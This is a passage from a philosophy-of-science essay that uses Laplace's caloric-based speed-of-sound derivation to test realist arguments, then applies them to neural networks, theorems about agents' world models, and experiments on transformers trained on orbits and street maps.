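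Part of this dispute concerns what scientists at the time believed. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical evidence can settle how Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier, two leading researchers on heat, regarded the claim that heat is material. But how firmly a scientist believed an assumption doesn't show whether the derivation required it.

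Vickers gives the example of Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond, who in the 1750s each built a telescope lens free of coloured fringes by combining two kinds of glass. They took the idea from the human eye, which they thought removed the fringes by passing light through two different materials. In fact, the brain corrects for the fringes after light has passed through the eye. The false belief gave the lens makers a reason to try two materials, but they worked out the lens itself from the way glass bends light.

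Caloric gave Laplace a similar reason to expect that air would grow warmer when squeezed. If Chang's claim is about how Laplace arrived at his explanation, the evidence from sound supports it. Psillos's claim is about what the derivation needs, and the algebra supports that claim. But Laplace's 1816 paper contained no derivation, so we have to choose which later one to examine. Vickers acknowledges that it is often unclear which derivation to choose, and that the choice can determine whether a posit counts as part of the derivation.

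### Psillos's test, applied to sound

Psillos stated when an assumption H is indispensable to a prediction P. Let H′ be the theory's other assumptions and A the background knowledge. Then H is indispensable if:

1. H, H′ and A together entail P.
2. H′ and A without H do not entail P.
3. No other available assumption, consistent with H′ and A, could replace H in the derivation.

He adds that a replacement must have some independent motivation and must be able to explain something. One can't simply assume the result.

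For the speed of sound, using Poisson's version of the theory, the parts are these:

- H: heat is an indestructible fluid, so a gas in a given state contains a definite amount of it, q.
- H′: air in a sound wave vibrates too quickly for heat to enter or leave.
- A: the gas law, the definitions of the two specific heats, and the rule that the speed of sound is the square root of elasticity divided by density.
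- P: speed = √(γ × pressure / density).

The first condition holds, since Poisson derived P in this way. The second depends on a small step in the derivation, which finds the heat needed for a small change in the gas by adding the heat for the change in pressure to the heat for the change in volume. If this rule is part of the background knowledge A, then P follows without H, and the derivation doesn't need the fluid. If it isn't, H must supply it, because when q depends only on pressure and volume, a small change in q is the sum of those two contributions.

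If H is needed for that step, the third condition depends on whether another assumption could have taken its place. Clausius's theory provided one in 1850. In that theory, the heat a gas takes in equals its gain in internal energy plus the work it does, which leads to the same rule of addition. In 1816 some physicists thought heat was motion, but nobody had turned that idea into an equation of this kind. So whether caloric was indispensable in 1816 depends on what "available" means.

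In 2006 Timothy Lyons complained that the third condition of Psillos's test does not specify when the replacement must be available. He also thought the condition irrelevant, because the existence of an alternative has no bearing on whether scientists used H. He proposed that realists credit whatever assumptions scientists used. By that rule they would have to credit q, which Poisson used even though it does not exist.

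Vickers repairs the test by limiting the replacements to weaker claims that H already contains. "The passengers are 50 kg too heavy" contains the weaker claim "the passengers are too heavy", which is enough for some purposes. If H contributes to a derivation only because it entails such a weaker claim, then only the weaker claim deserves belief. For sound, that claim is the rule of addition, which follows from H, completes the derivation, and is still part of physics. On the repaired test, the fluid was therefore already idle in 1816. Mario Alai defends the repair by arguing that someone who reasons from an effect to its explanation is entitled only to the weakest assumption that would explain it.

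The same test has a different result for Laplace's other prediction, that specific heat falls with pressure. The rule of addition is not enough to derive this prediction, which also needs the false assumption that a gas contains a definite amount of heat, so that assumption was a working posit. A realist of the 1820s who carefully applied the test to Delaroche and Bérard's faulty measurements would have concluded that the assumption was true.

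The weakening can also go too far. Any theory entails that things behave *as if* it were true, and that much weaker claim is always enough to derive the prediction. Vickers accepts that realists need some way to exclude it. Florian Boge and Dana Tulodziecki have offered counterexamples to the repaired test from nuclear physics and the miasma theory of disease.

### The objection from hindsight

It is easy to say the fluid played no part in the theory's success now that we know it does not exist. Kyle Stanford generalized this objection in 2006. He argues that realists use current science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that they pick the same parts.

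Psillos answers that one can find the source of a theory's success without looking at the theory that replaced it. His example is the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory explained 531 arcseconds per century of this turning by the pull of the other planets. Before he had a theory of his own, Einstein could see that this success came from Newton's law of attraction, and he required his new theory to reproduce that law as a special case.

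The history of caloric gives each of them some support. Poisson saw, without help from later physics, that the formula for sound did not need Laplace's model of molecular forces, and physicists later abandoned that model. But he kept q, which the formula did not need either.

Cases of this kind make Vickers doubt that philosophers yet have a recipe for finding the working posits of a current theory. Such a recipe would go backwards through a derivation and keep only what each step requires. Finding some of the idle posits may be a more realistic goal, and would at least show which parts of a theory its successes do not support.

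### Structural realism

Some realists now defend only the relations between entities, not the entities themselves. In the early 1900s Henri Poincaré pointed to Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light. Fresnel had derived them from a theory of vibrations in an ether, and they survived unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Poincaré concluded that science can discover how things are related but not what they are. John Worrall revived this position in 1989, and it is now known as structural realism.

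Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, tested this idea by comparing how the caloric theory and the modern theory explain why bodies expand when heated. In the caloric theory, added caloric increases the repulsion between caloric particles, which pushes the body outwards. In the modern theory, added energy makes the molecules collide harder and more often, which raises the pressure and pushes the body outwards. Both theories relate heat, outward push and volume in the same way, although they differ on what heat is and what causes the push. Votsis and Schurz think this shared relation explains why the caloric account worked. Schurz has also proved that, under certain conditions, a new theory that keeps an old one's successes must keep some of its structure. Latent heat fits the pattern less neatly. Black had discovered that ice stays at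 the same temperature while it melts, but there was no independent evidence for his explanation that the caloric combined with the water and became undetectable.

Structural realism fits the speed of sound well because pressure and volume obey the same equation in both theories. But it is hard to say exactly what "structure" means. One proposal, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, is to replace each theoretical term with "there is something that". When Laplace's theory is rewritten this way, part of it is true. There is something that depends only on the state of a gas and stays constant during a sound vibration, namely entropy. The statement becomes false if we add that any heat entering the gas increases this something by an amount equal to the heat. So the Ramsey version of the full theory is false, and someone still has to choose which part to keep.

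A structural claim can also be too weak. Max Newman showed in 1928 that if a theory gets all the observable facts right and the world contains enough objects, some set of relations among those objects will fit the theory's structure. To claim more, a structural realist has to say which relations are the real ones.

Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suspects that words mislead us here. Physicists can keep a word while changing the theory completely, or drop it while keeping much of the theory. If physicists had kept using "caloric" for the quantity that stays constant in a sound wave, philosophers might now cite Laplace as an example of continuity between theories.

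### Whether Laplace made a novel prediction

Physicists had measured the speed of sound long before 1816, so Laplace did not predict it in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a less strict standard, use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build or adjust the theory. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for decades, but Einstein did not use it to build general relativity, so it counts as use-novel.

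Critics object that the evidence for a theory should not depend on what its author knew or intended. Worrall answers by asking whether the theory needed an observation to set its free parameters, the adjustable numbers that he separates from its core. An observation supports the core if the theory gets it right with parameters set from other data, but not if scientists set a parameter to fit it.

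Here the core is the claim that sound vibrations are adiabatic, and the parameter is γ. Poisson calculated his value of γ from the speed of sound, so the speed could not then count as evidence for the core. Others measured γ on gases in vessels. With their values, the formula closes 84 to 89% of the gap between Newton's figure and the speed measured in 1738, and this result is use-novel because those values did not depend on sound.

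However, the support is a little weaker than it looks. Laplace was trying to explain why Newton's calculated speed was too low, and warming interested him because it would raise the speed. The direction of the correction is therefore poor evidence, but its size is better evidence because it was nearly right and he could not choose it. Newton's perfect agreement with experiment was much weaker evidence because he had adjusted both his particles and his vapour to get it.

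How much a novel prediction supports a theory also depends on how easily it could have come true by luck. Immanuel Velikovsky believed that Venus had recently come out of Jupiter as a comet, and in 1950 he predicted on that basis that it would be hot. Venus is very hot, though most astronomers had expected otherwise. Vickers regards the prediction as novel but unimpressive, because almost any temperature above about 50 °C would have counted as a success.

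### What the speed of sound could favour

A likelihood ratio makes this precise. Suppose two mechanisms, M₁ and M₂, could explain some evidence E. Then

odds of M₁ against M₂ after E = odds before E × (probability of E if M₁ is true / probability of E if M₂ is true)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally probable under both mechanisms, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however accurate the prediction was.

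Clément and Desormes measured γ as 1.354, close to the 1.425 that the speed of sound requires. If Laplace was right that the air warms, we would expect agreement this close and can set its probability near 1. If warming had nothing to do with the speed of sound, the agreement was luck. Assuming, for illustration, that the measured γ could then have fallen anywhere between 1 and 2 with equal probability, the chance of its landing at least as close as it did is about 14%. The agreement therefore favours warming by about 7 to 1.

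Laplace's correct prediction of the speed of sound doesn't favor either caloric or the modern theory of heat over the other. As Mendoza pointed out, every theory of heat gives the same factor of γ, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

Still, supporters of caloric were understandably encouraged. A physicist in 1816 might have given a 50% probability to caloric with warming, 10% to heat as motion with warming, and 40% to no warming. With the likelihoods above, the agreement would raise caloric to 76% and heat as motion to 15%, and lower no warming to 9%. Caloric would become much more probable, but it would still be five times as probable as heat as motion, just as it was before. To choose between them, the physicist would need an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, such as Joule's with escaping air.

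### How many successful theories are true

The probability that a successful theory is true also depends on how common true theories are. Peter Lewis made this point against Laudan in 2001, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example. Suppose that 1 theory in 50 is true, that true theories always succeed, and that 5% of false theories succeed as well. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and all of them succeed. Of the 980 false ones, 49 succeed. The proportion of successful theories that are true is then

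20 / (20 + 49) ≈ 29%

Success is a good test in this example even though most of the successful theories are false, because it raises the probability that a theory is true from 2% to 29%. If half of all theories were true, success would raise it to 95%. Laudan's list may therefore show that true theories used to be rare, not that success is a bad guide to truth. If 5% of false theories succeeded, as before, his ratio of six to one would result if 1 theory in 121 were true.

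The calculation also shows that, without some idea of what proportion of theories are true, realists can't infer that successful theories are usually true from the fact that false theories seldom succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier probabilistic version of the no-miracles argument made this mistake.

### The no-miracles argument for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument to trained networks. They say a network works much like a theory because it condenses a large body of data into something that predicts new cases. They argue that networks predict so well, in tasks from recognising images to writing code, that their success would be a miracle if their internal representations did not correspond at least roughly to things and laws in the world. They conclude that successful networks contain something like approximate theories of their subjects, and that these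 theories get closer to the truth as the networks predict better.

Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they count a pattern of activations as a representation only if it carries information about some property, the network uses that information, and it is possible to make the network misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher inserts activations from a picture of a dog while the network is processing a picture of a cat, the network should become more likely to treat the cat as a dog.

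The argument does rule out a network that has only memorised its training examples, since such a network would fail on new ones. But a network can also succeed by learning a real and reliable regularity that isn't the true mechanism, as Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network seems to have done. So a network's success is good evidence that it has found some real pattern in its data, but much weaker evidence that it has found the true mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or "bags of faulty heuristics", rules that work in familiar cases without following the real mechanism.

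They also apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of how a network works. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer and how the network responds to interventions, it is probably close to what the network does. This version is more convincing because the evidence includes the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. But it supports a claim only about the network. A researcher could describe the Keplerian network perfectly without learning anything about gravity.

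### Van Fraassen's alternative explanation

Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, argued in 1980 that the success of science can be explained without assuming that its theories are true. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. He compared this with natural selection. Mice run from cats because mice that did not run left few descendants, which explains the behavior without assuming that mice understand cats.

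This is debatable as an account of science, but it describes training almost literally. The training program changes the weights wherever a change lowers the error. Developers then compare several trained networks and keep the one that does best. A network produced this way should predict well on cases like its training data, whatever mechanism it uses.

Realists usually reply that selection explains why we are left with successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. The reply is fair, and it applies to networks too, since something about the weights must account for a network's good predictions. That could be the right mechanism, but it could also be curve-fitting, as in the planet example. Training favours the right mechanism only if that mechanism lowers the error or the network's inductive bias happens to favour it.

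Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, thinks that novel predictions are especially vulnerable to van Fraassen's argument, even though nobody can select a theory for success it has not yet had. Over a long period, many scientists propose many competing theories, and some will make successful novel predictions without being true. Similarly, if 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them will get all ten right. That person made genuine predictions, but their success doesn't make them any more likely to guess the eleventh toss correctly.

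The same can happen when developers try many networks on one held-out test and keep the winner. The test then becomes part of the selection, so the winner's score is no longer fully use-novel. A fresh test solves this problem, because a network that won by luck won't keep succeeding. Good networks do keep succeeding on thousands of new examples, so luck doesn't explain their success. But a shortcut that worked throughout the training data will also keep working as long as the new examples come from the same source.

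In terms of Lewis's example, the important number is the proportion of networks with the wrong mechanism that still pass the test. Suppose again that 1 in 50 networks has the right mechanism and that all of those pass. If 5% of the others pass, a pass raises the probability of the right mechanism from 2% to 29%. If 95% pass, the probability rises only to 2.1%. Nobody knows the true figures for most networks, and the starting figure of 1 in 50 depends heavily on the networks' inductive bias.

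### How a network differs from Laplace's theory

Philosophers could argue about whether caloric was idle because Poisson had written down his derivation, so they could remove an assumption and see whether the conclusion still followed. A network has no such derivation. Researchers can record every multiplication and addition that leads from an input to an output, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that this record is formally a proof that the network gives that output. But the record doesn't state assumptions such as "heat is a fluid" or "no heat escapes". Researchers have to work out which numbers, if any, represent an assumption before they can ask whether it is idle.

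The two also differ in how much can be adjusted to fit the data. Laplace's formula had one free parameter, which experimenters could measure without using sound, while Vafa and colleagues' network had 109 million weights, all set by training on simulated orbits. Fitted parameters are not always suspect. If you draw tickets from an urn and 30% of them are black, you have good evidence that about 30% of all the tickets are, even though you chose that number to fit the draws. The inference works because you already know how drawing from an urn works or, in Worrall's terms, because the core has independent support. The layout of a transformer provides no such core, because it contains no claim about planets and developers use much the same layout for text, images and orbits.

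The evidence for Laplace's formula came from two kinds of experiment, one on gases in vessels and one on sound in open air. The examples in a network's held-out test are use-novel, since training did not use them, but they usually come from the training distribution, so a network with the wrong mechanism has a good chance of getting them right. Vafa and colleagues ran a test closer to Laplace's case. They trained a network on orbits and then tested what it had learned about forces, and it failed.

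Researchers who study networks have one large advantage over Laplace, because they can intervene on any part of the system. Laplace could not take the caloric out of a sample of air and measure the speed of sound again.

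## What can be proved about behaviour and internal structure

Several theorems concern how much we can infer about a mechanism from data, or about an agent's model of the world from its choices. Some of them limit what we can infer, and an example with two variables shows why.

### Why more data may not help

Suppose a doctor asks 100 people whether they slept badly and whether they feel anxious, with these results:

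| | Anxious | Not anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Slept badly | 30 | 10 |
| Slept well | 20 | 40 |

Perhaps poor sleep causes anxiety. Then 40% of people sleep badly for reasons other than anxiety, and 75% of them become anxious, as do a third of those who sleep well. This gives 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% with both problems, as in the table. Or perhaps anxiety causes poor sleep. Then half of people are anxious for reasons other than poor sleep, and 60% of them sleep badly, compared with 20% of people who aren't anxious. This also gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% with both problems, and the other three numbers match the table too.

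A network trained on such data could learn that a poor sleeper has a 75% chance of being anxious, which is correct on either explanation. But suppose the doctor gives everyone a pill that guarantees a good night's sleep. The share of anxious people then falls from 50% to 33% if poor sleep causes anxiety, but stays at 50% if anxiety causes poor sleep.

Researchers write P(anxious | slept well) for the share of anxious people among those who happened to sleep well, and P(anxious | do(slept well)) for the share after someone makes everybody sleep well. The first share is a third in the survey, but this does not determine the second. Surveying a million people would not help, because both explanations predict the same answers, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1.

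A hidden third factor could also produce the table. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give an example in which the students who spend the least time on problem sets get the highest grades. Ability presumably explains both, so struggling students should not conclude that they ought to work less. They stress that such questions require a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions, or expert knowledge about which explanations are plausible.

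In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this point, called the causal hierarchy theorem. As Richens and Everitt (2024) summarise it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, even someone who could answer every question about observed probabilities would almost always be unable to work out the effects of all interventions. "Almost always" means that a causal system picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception. Observations can still answer some causal questions when combined with other knowledge. For example, the doctor could rule out one explanation by learning, from a source other than the table, that the poor sleep began a month before the anxiety.

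### What an agent's choices leave open

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Unlike a survey, a record of its behaviour includes what happened after each choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even this record can be too little to predict what the agent will do in new conditions.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment works, both for patients with good blood pressure and for patients with poor blood pressure. Now doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues write down two internal models that fit everything observed so far but give different recovery rates for these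 patients:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, without the second drug | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the other | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree only about how patients with naturally poor blood pressure would respond if a drug improved it. Nobody has observed that, so nobody can tell from the system's past behaviour which treatment it will choose. The example rules out incompetence by assuming that the system makes no mistakes about the conditions it was trained in and always picks the better treatment according to its own model.

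Past behaviour does narrow the possibilities. By Bellot and colleagues' formula, B's advantage over A with the second drug must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points in any model that fits the past behaviour. The width of that range, 120 points, is twice the share of patients whose blood pressure was not already good. If 95% of patients had already had good blood pressure, the range would be only 10 points wide. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to conditions that were already common. Bellot and colleagues also prove that no record of past behaviour can rule out either treatment if the observer knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not what.

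### When a term of a false theory refers to something real

Some positive results are possible when success extends over more than one kind of situation. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, explains a theorem about scientific theories that he proved in 2009. It concerns an old theory with a term φ that experimenters can detect in at least two kinds of situation:

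- in situation A₁, φ is present if and only if R₁ happens
- in situation A₂, φ is present if and only if R₂ happens

Together, these rules let a scientist predict how a substance will behave in A₂ from how it behaved in A₁, without having tried A₂. Suppose a later theory makes the same predictions from quite different ideas. Schurz proves that, under certain conditions, the later theory must contain a description φ* that applies in those situations exactly when φ does. If the later theory is true, φ referred indirectly to whatever φ* describes.

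The two theories must describe observations in the same terms, and neither may imply anything about which situation an experimenter will choose. The later theory must also rely on its own theoretical ideas to get from A₁ to A₂, and the proof starts from this requirement. The later theory therefore needs a description of the substance, one that follows from R₁ and implies R₂, and a second description for substances in which R₁ does not occur. Schurz shows that the second description is the negation of the first, so a single description, φ*, is enough.

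His main example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off. Their theory successfully connected burning, the roasting of metals and the dissolving of metals in acid through the term "dephlogistication", the loss of phlogiston. That term corresponds to atoms giving up electrons to a partner such as oxygen, but "phlogiston" itself has no such counterpart.

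Caloric theory also has a candidate for φ. For the speed of sound, it is the caloric that becomes latent when air expands, because Laplace used it to connect gases in vessels with sound in open air. In modern physics, the work the air does on its surroundings plays the same role, and for small changes the two amounts are equal. But such a correspondence holds only where the old theory succeeded, so it fails in Joule's experiment, where escaping air expanded without doing any work.

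The theorem does not apply if φ appears in only one kind of situation. Schurz mentions Aristotle's physics, which had a separate cause for each kind of motion and so has no correspondence with Newton's. The theorem also relates an old theory to its successor, so Laplace could not have used it to find out which of his terms would last.

### Agents that cope with interventions

Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some best controller of a system responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That could mean giving the same response in every state. The theorem therefore does not prove that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it, although people have often cited it as proof of this in discussions of AI agents.

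Richens and Everitt prove something closer to the popular reading. Their method is to find the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a person in the sleep example is anxious. With probability q, an experimenter makes the person anxious directly, say with an alarming phone call, and otherwise gives them the sleeping pill. The agent receives the value of q but no information about which of the two happened. The chance that the person is anxious is

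q + (1 − q) × p

where p is the share of people who are anxious after taking the pill. A perfect agent bets on "anxious" as soon as this exceeds one half. If it switches at q = 25%, then p must be a third, so the pill reduces anxiety and poor sleep is a cause of it. If it bets on "anxious" for every q above zero, then p is a half and the pill does nothing for anxiety. The agent's bets reveal the direction of cause and effect, which the survey could not.

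Richens and Everitt prove that a researcher can recover the complete causal model in this way, including variables that affect the agent's payoff but that the agent never observes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition. An agent that keeps its payoff high through every disturbance must account for whatever directly causes the payoff, then for the causes of those causes, and so on.

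The model can be recovered even if the agent is imperfect. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. In the betting example, an agent whose chance of winning is up to 4 percentage points below the best could switch anywhere between q = 22% and q = 28%. That puts p between 0.31 and 0.36, which is still precise enough to tell the two explanations apart. However, the error can hide weak causal links.

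This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent that bets well after the pill must already have information about the pill's effects, which it could not have got from the survey alone. Richens and Everitt say that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot generalise in this way, if its training data do not determine one. Their theorem therefore establishes what a robust agent must have learned, but gives no reason to expect that training will produce such an agent.

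The proof requires the agent to do well under every mixture of interventions on every variable that affects its payoff, which is more than any practical test covers. In rare, finely balanced environments, even this much robustness is not enough. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, but they do not prove it. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, as when a program labels images. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect it, such as a robot in a factory.

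### Agents that achieve long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that an agent is competent at many goals in one unchanging environment, rather than robust to interventions. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The paper defines a world model as a list of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences.

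Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability p each time it pushes. A researcher tells it to turn left or right, then push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. After a left turn, the robot succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and after a right turn, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The researcher repeats the task with different values of r and records only the robot's first turn.

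If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore turns right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. From that switch alone, the researcher can infer that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. Longer goals give narrower ranges. If the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n sub-goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, Richens and colleagues prove that

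error in p ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit in percentage points for δ = 0.1:

| Sub-goals (n) | Door that opens 30% of the time | Door that opens 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21.6 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

To halve the error, the agent must manage goals about four times as long. Rare events are a particular weakness, because an agent can be competent at goals with 101 sub-goals without having learned whether something happens 1% of the time or never. This matters if the event is an accident.

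Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. It only has to pick the action most likely to work next, which it can do without any information about how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. So the method may work on less competent agents than the theorem assumes, at least in small environments.

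*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. At one half or above, an agent could toss a coin at every either-or question and still meet the standard, so its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose a perfect agent would rather bet on the door opening once than on its staying shut four times in a row, but would rather bet on its staying shut three times in a row than on its opening once. Then p must be between 0.28 and 0.32. With such questions, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

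Cifuentes extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully see. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must have information about the hidden probabilities to choose its first turn correctly. This is because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without any sign that it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world. He also warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, since his proof lets them wander at random for as long as they need.

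### Recoverable is weaker than used

These theorems concern an agent's policy, which is the actions it would take for every goal and every history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that finding a world model in the policy does not show that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

A robot could store a list of answers to the door questions, with "right" if r is 0, 1 or 2 and "left" if r is 3 or more. Anyone can work out from the list that p is about 0.3. But the robot only looks up its answers, as with the lookup table of planetary positions. No part of the robot represents p or calculates with it, so the robot has no internal model of the door.

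Real networks plausibly compute their answers from something more compact than a list, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. The number of goals a general agent faces grows very rapidly with their length, so a network of limited size could not list an answer for each. But this argument depends on the network's size and inductive bias, while the theorems hold for any agent, however it is built. The proof by Richens and colleagues also needs only n goals for each probability, few enough for a list.

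*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses the agent's internal structure more directly than the earlier theorems do. In those theorems, the agent receives an explicit description of its task or of the change in its environment, and the researcher extracts the model by varying that description. The 2026 paper removes the description, so the agent has only its own experience to go on, and any information it has about which environment it is in must be in its memory. However, information can be in memory without affecting what the agent does.

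A list of transition probabilities can also fail to show what causes what. If a state consists of how a person slept and how anxious they are, both recorded at the same moment, an agent can be optimal at every goal without any information about which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same environment.

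The method can also miss a model. An agent might have learned its environment accurately but plan badly, and so fail the competence condition. Probes of its activations might then find knowledge that its behaviour does not reveal.

### How the choice of tests can flatter a theory

All the positive results require success over a whole range of situations. Scientists and developers test only some situations, and often favour those where their theories already work. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) studied the consequences in 2,301 computer simulations of scientific communities.

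Each simulated world had between three and eight variables and contained patches of regular structure surrounded by noise. The simulated scientists were 20 to 200 small neural networks that collected data, fitted theories to the data and copied parts of one another's theories. They tended to take new samples where their theories had already predicted well. Louis and Dubova compared how well each theory fitted the data its network had collected (its perceived success) with how well it did on fresh data (its actual success). They drew 1,000 fresh points from the whole simulated world, assigned each point to the community that had been sampling closest to it, and tested each theory only on the points assigned to its network's community.

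As the worlds became more complex, perceived success stayed about the same while actual success fell. Louis and Dubova then searched for the social arrangements that maximised perceived success. Compared with randomly chosen arrangements, the ones they found ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only at the 32nd for actual success. These rankings are more informative than the raw gap between the two measures, because they describe one measure as an absolute error and the other as a percentage error.

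Part of the problem was overfitting, since the scientists judged their theories on the same data they had used to build them. The search always chose the largest networks available, which can memorise the most noise. Testing on held-out data would reveal the overfitting, but not failures outside the regions that data covers.

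## Experiments that test prediction against transfer to new tasks

Giving a trained network a new task that depends on the same mechanism can reveal failures that held-out data would miss. A network that predicts orbits by computing forces, for example, should quickly learn to output the forces. In most of the studies below, the experimenters used simulated worlds or games, so they knew the true mechanism.

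### Legal moves and street maps

Early studies trained networks on lists of moves from games and checked whether the networks' predicted moves were legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed how weak this check can be. It considers a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until all seven columns are full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

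Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the networks' predicted turns were legal, and the networks usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also performed badly when they had to take detours. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the true map.

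### A network trained on orbits

The street-map study tested networks on the task they were trained for, but Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study of orbits tested a network on new tasks. The researchers simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the sun's mass, and left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

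The network's R² on held-out systems was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output gravitational forces. They first used our solar system and supplied the true force for 1% of the observations, but the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. Next they used 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each, plus two known forces from each of 1,000 test systems. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance.

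To find out what law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many formulas and keeps those that are both simple and accurate. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them. The program instead found a different formula for each of five random samples of test cases:

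| Sample | Formula for the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas don't include distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and based its answers on the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that program's answers in all five samples, so the data were sufficient and the search worked.

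Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test systems, so a simpler reading is that the network's answers follow no simple law and the formulas are failed fits. For example, if the masses are in solar units, the second formula gives almost the same force for every planet, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass.

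They also tested three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. According to Newton's law, the force multiplied by the squared distance is the same everywhere on an orbit (0.0212 in the published example), so one known value is enough to calculate the rest. Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law, although the models had been trained on a great deal of physics. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and because the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, a model could fail by not recognising them as such.

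### Respecting and distinguishing states

Force is one of many quantities that depend on a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a network on many small invented tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, then examine its answers to new inputs.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m(x) the network's answer to x after fine-tuning on one of these tasks. If the answers are all 0 or 1, the two scores are:

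- respecting state: R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )
- distinguishing state: D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

The probabilities are averages over random pairs of inputs and random tasks.

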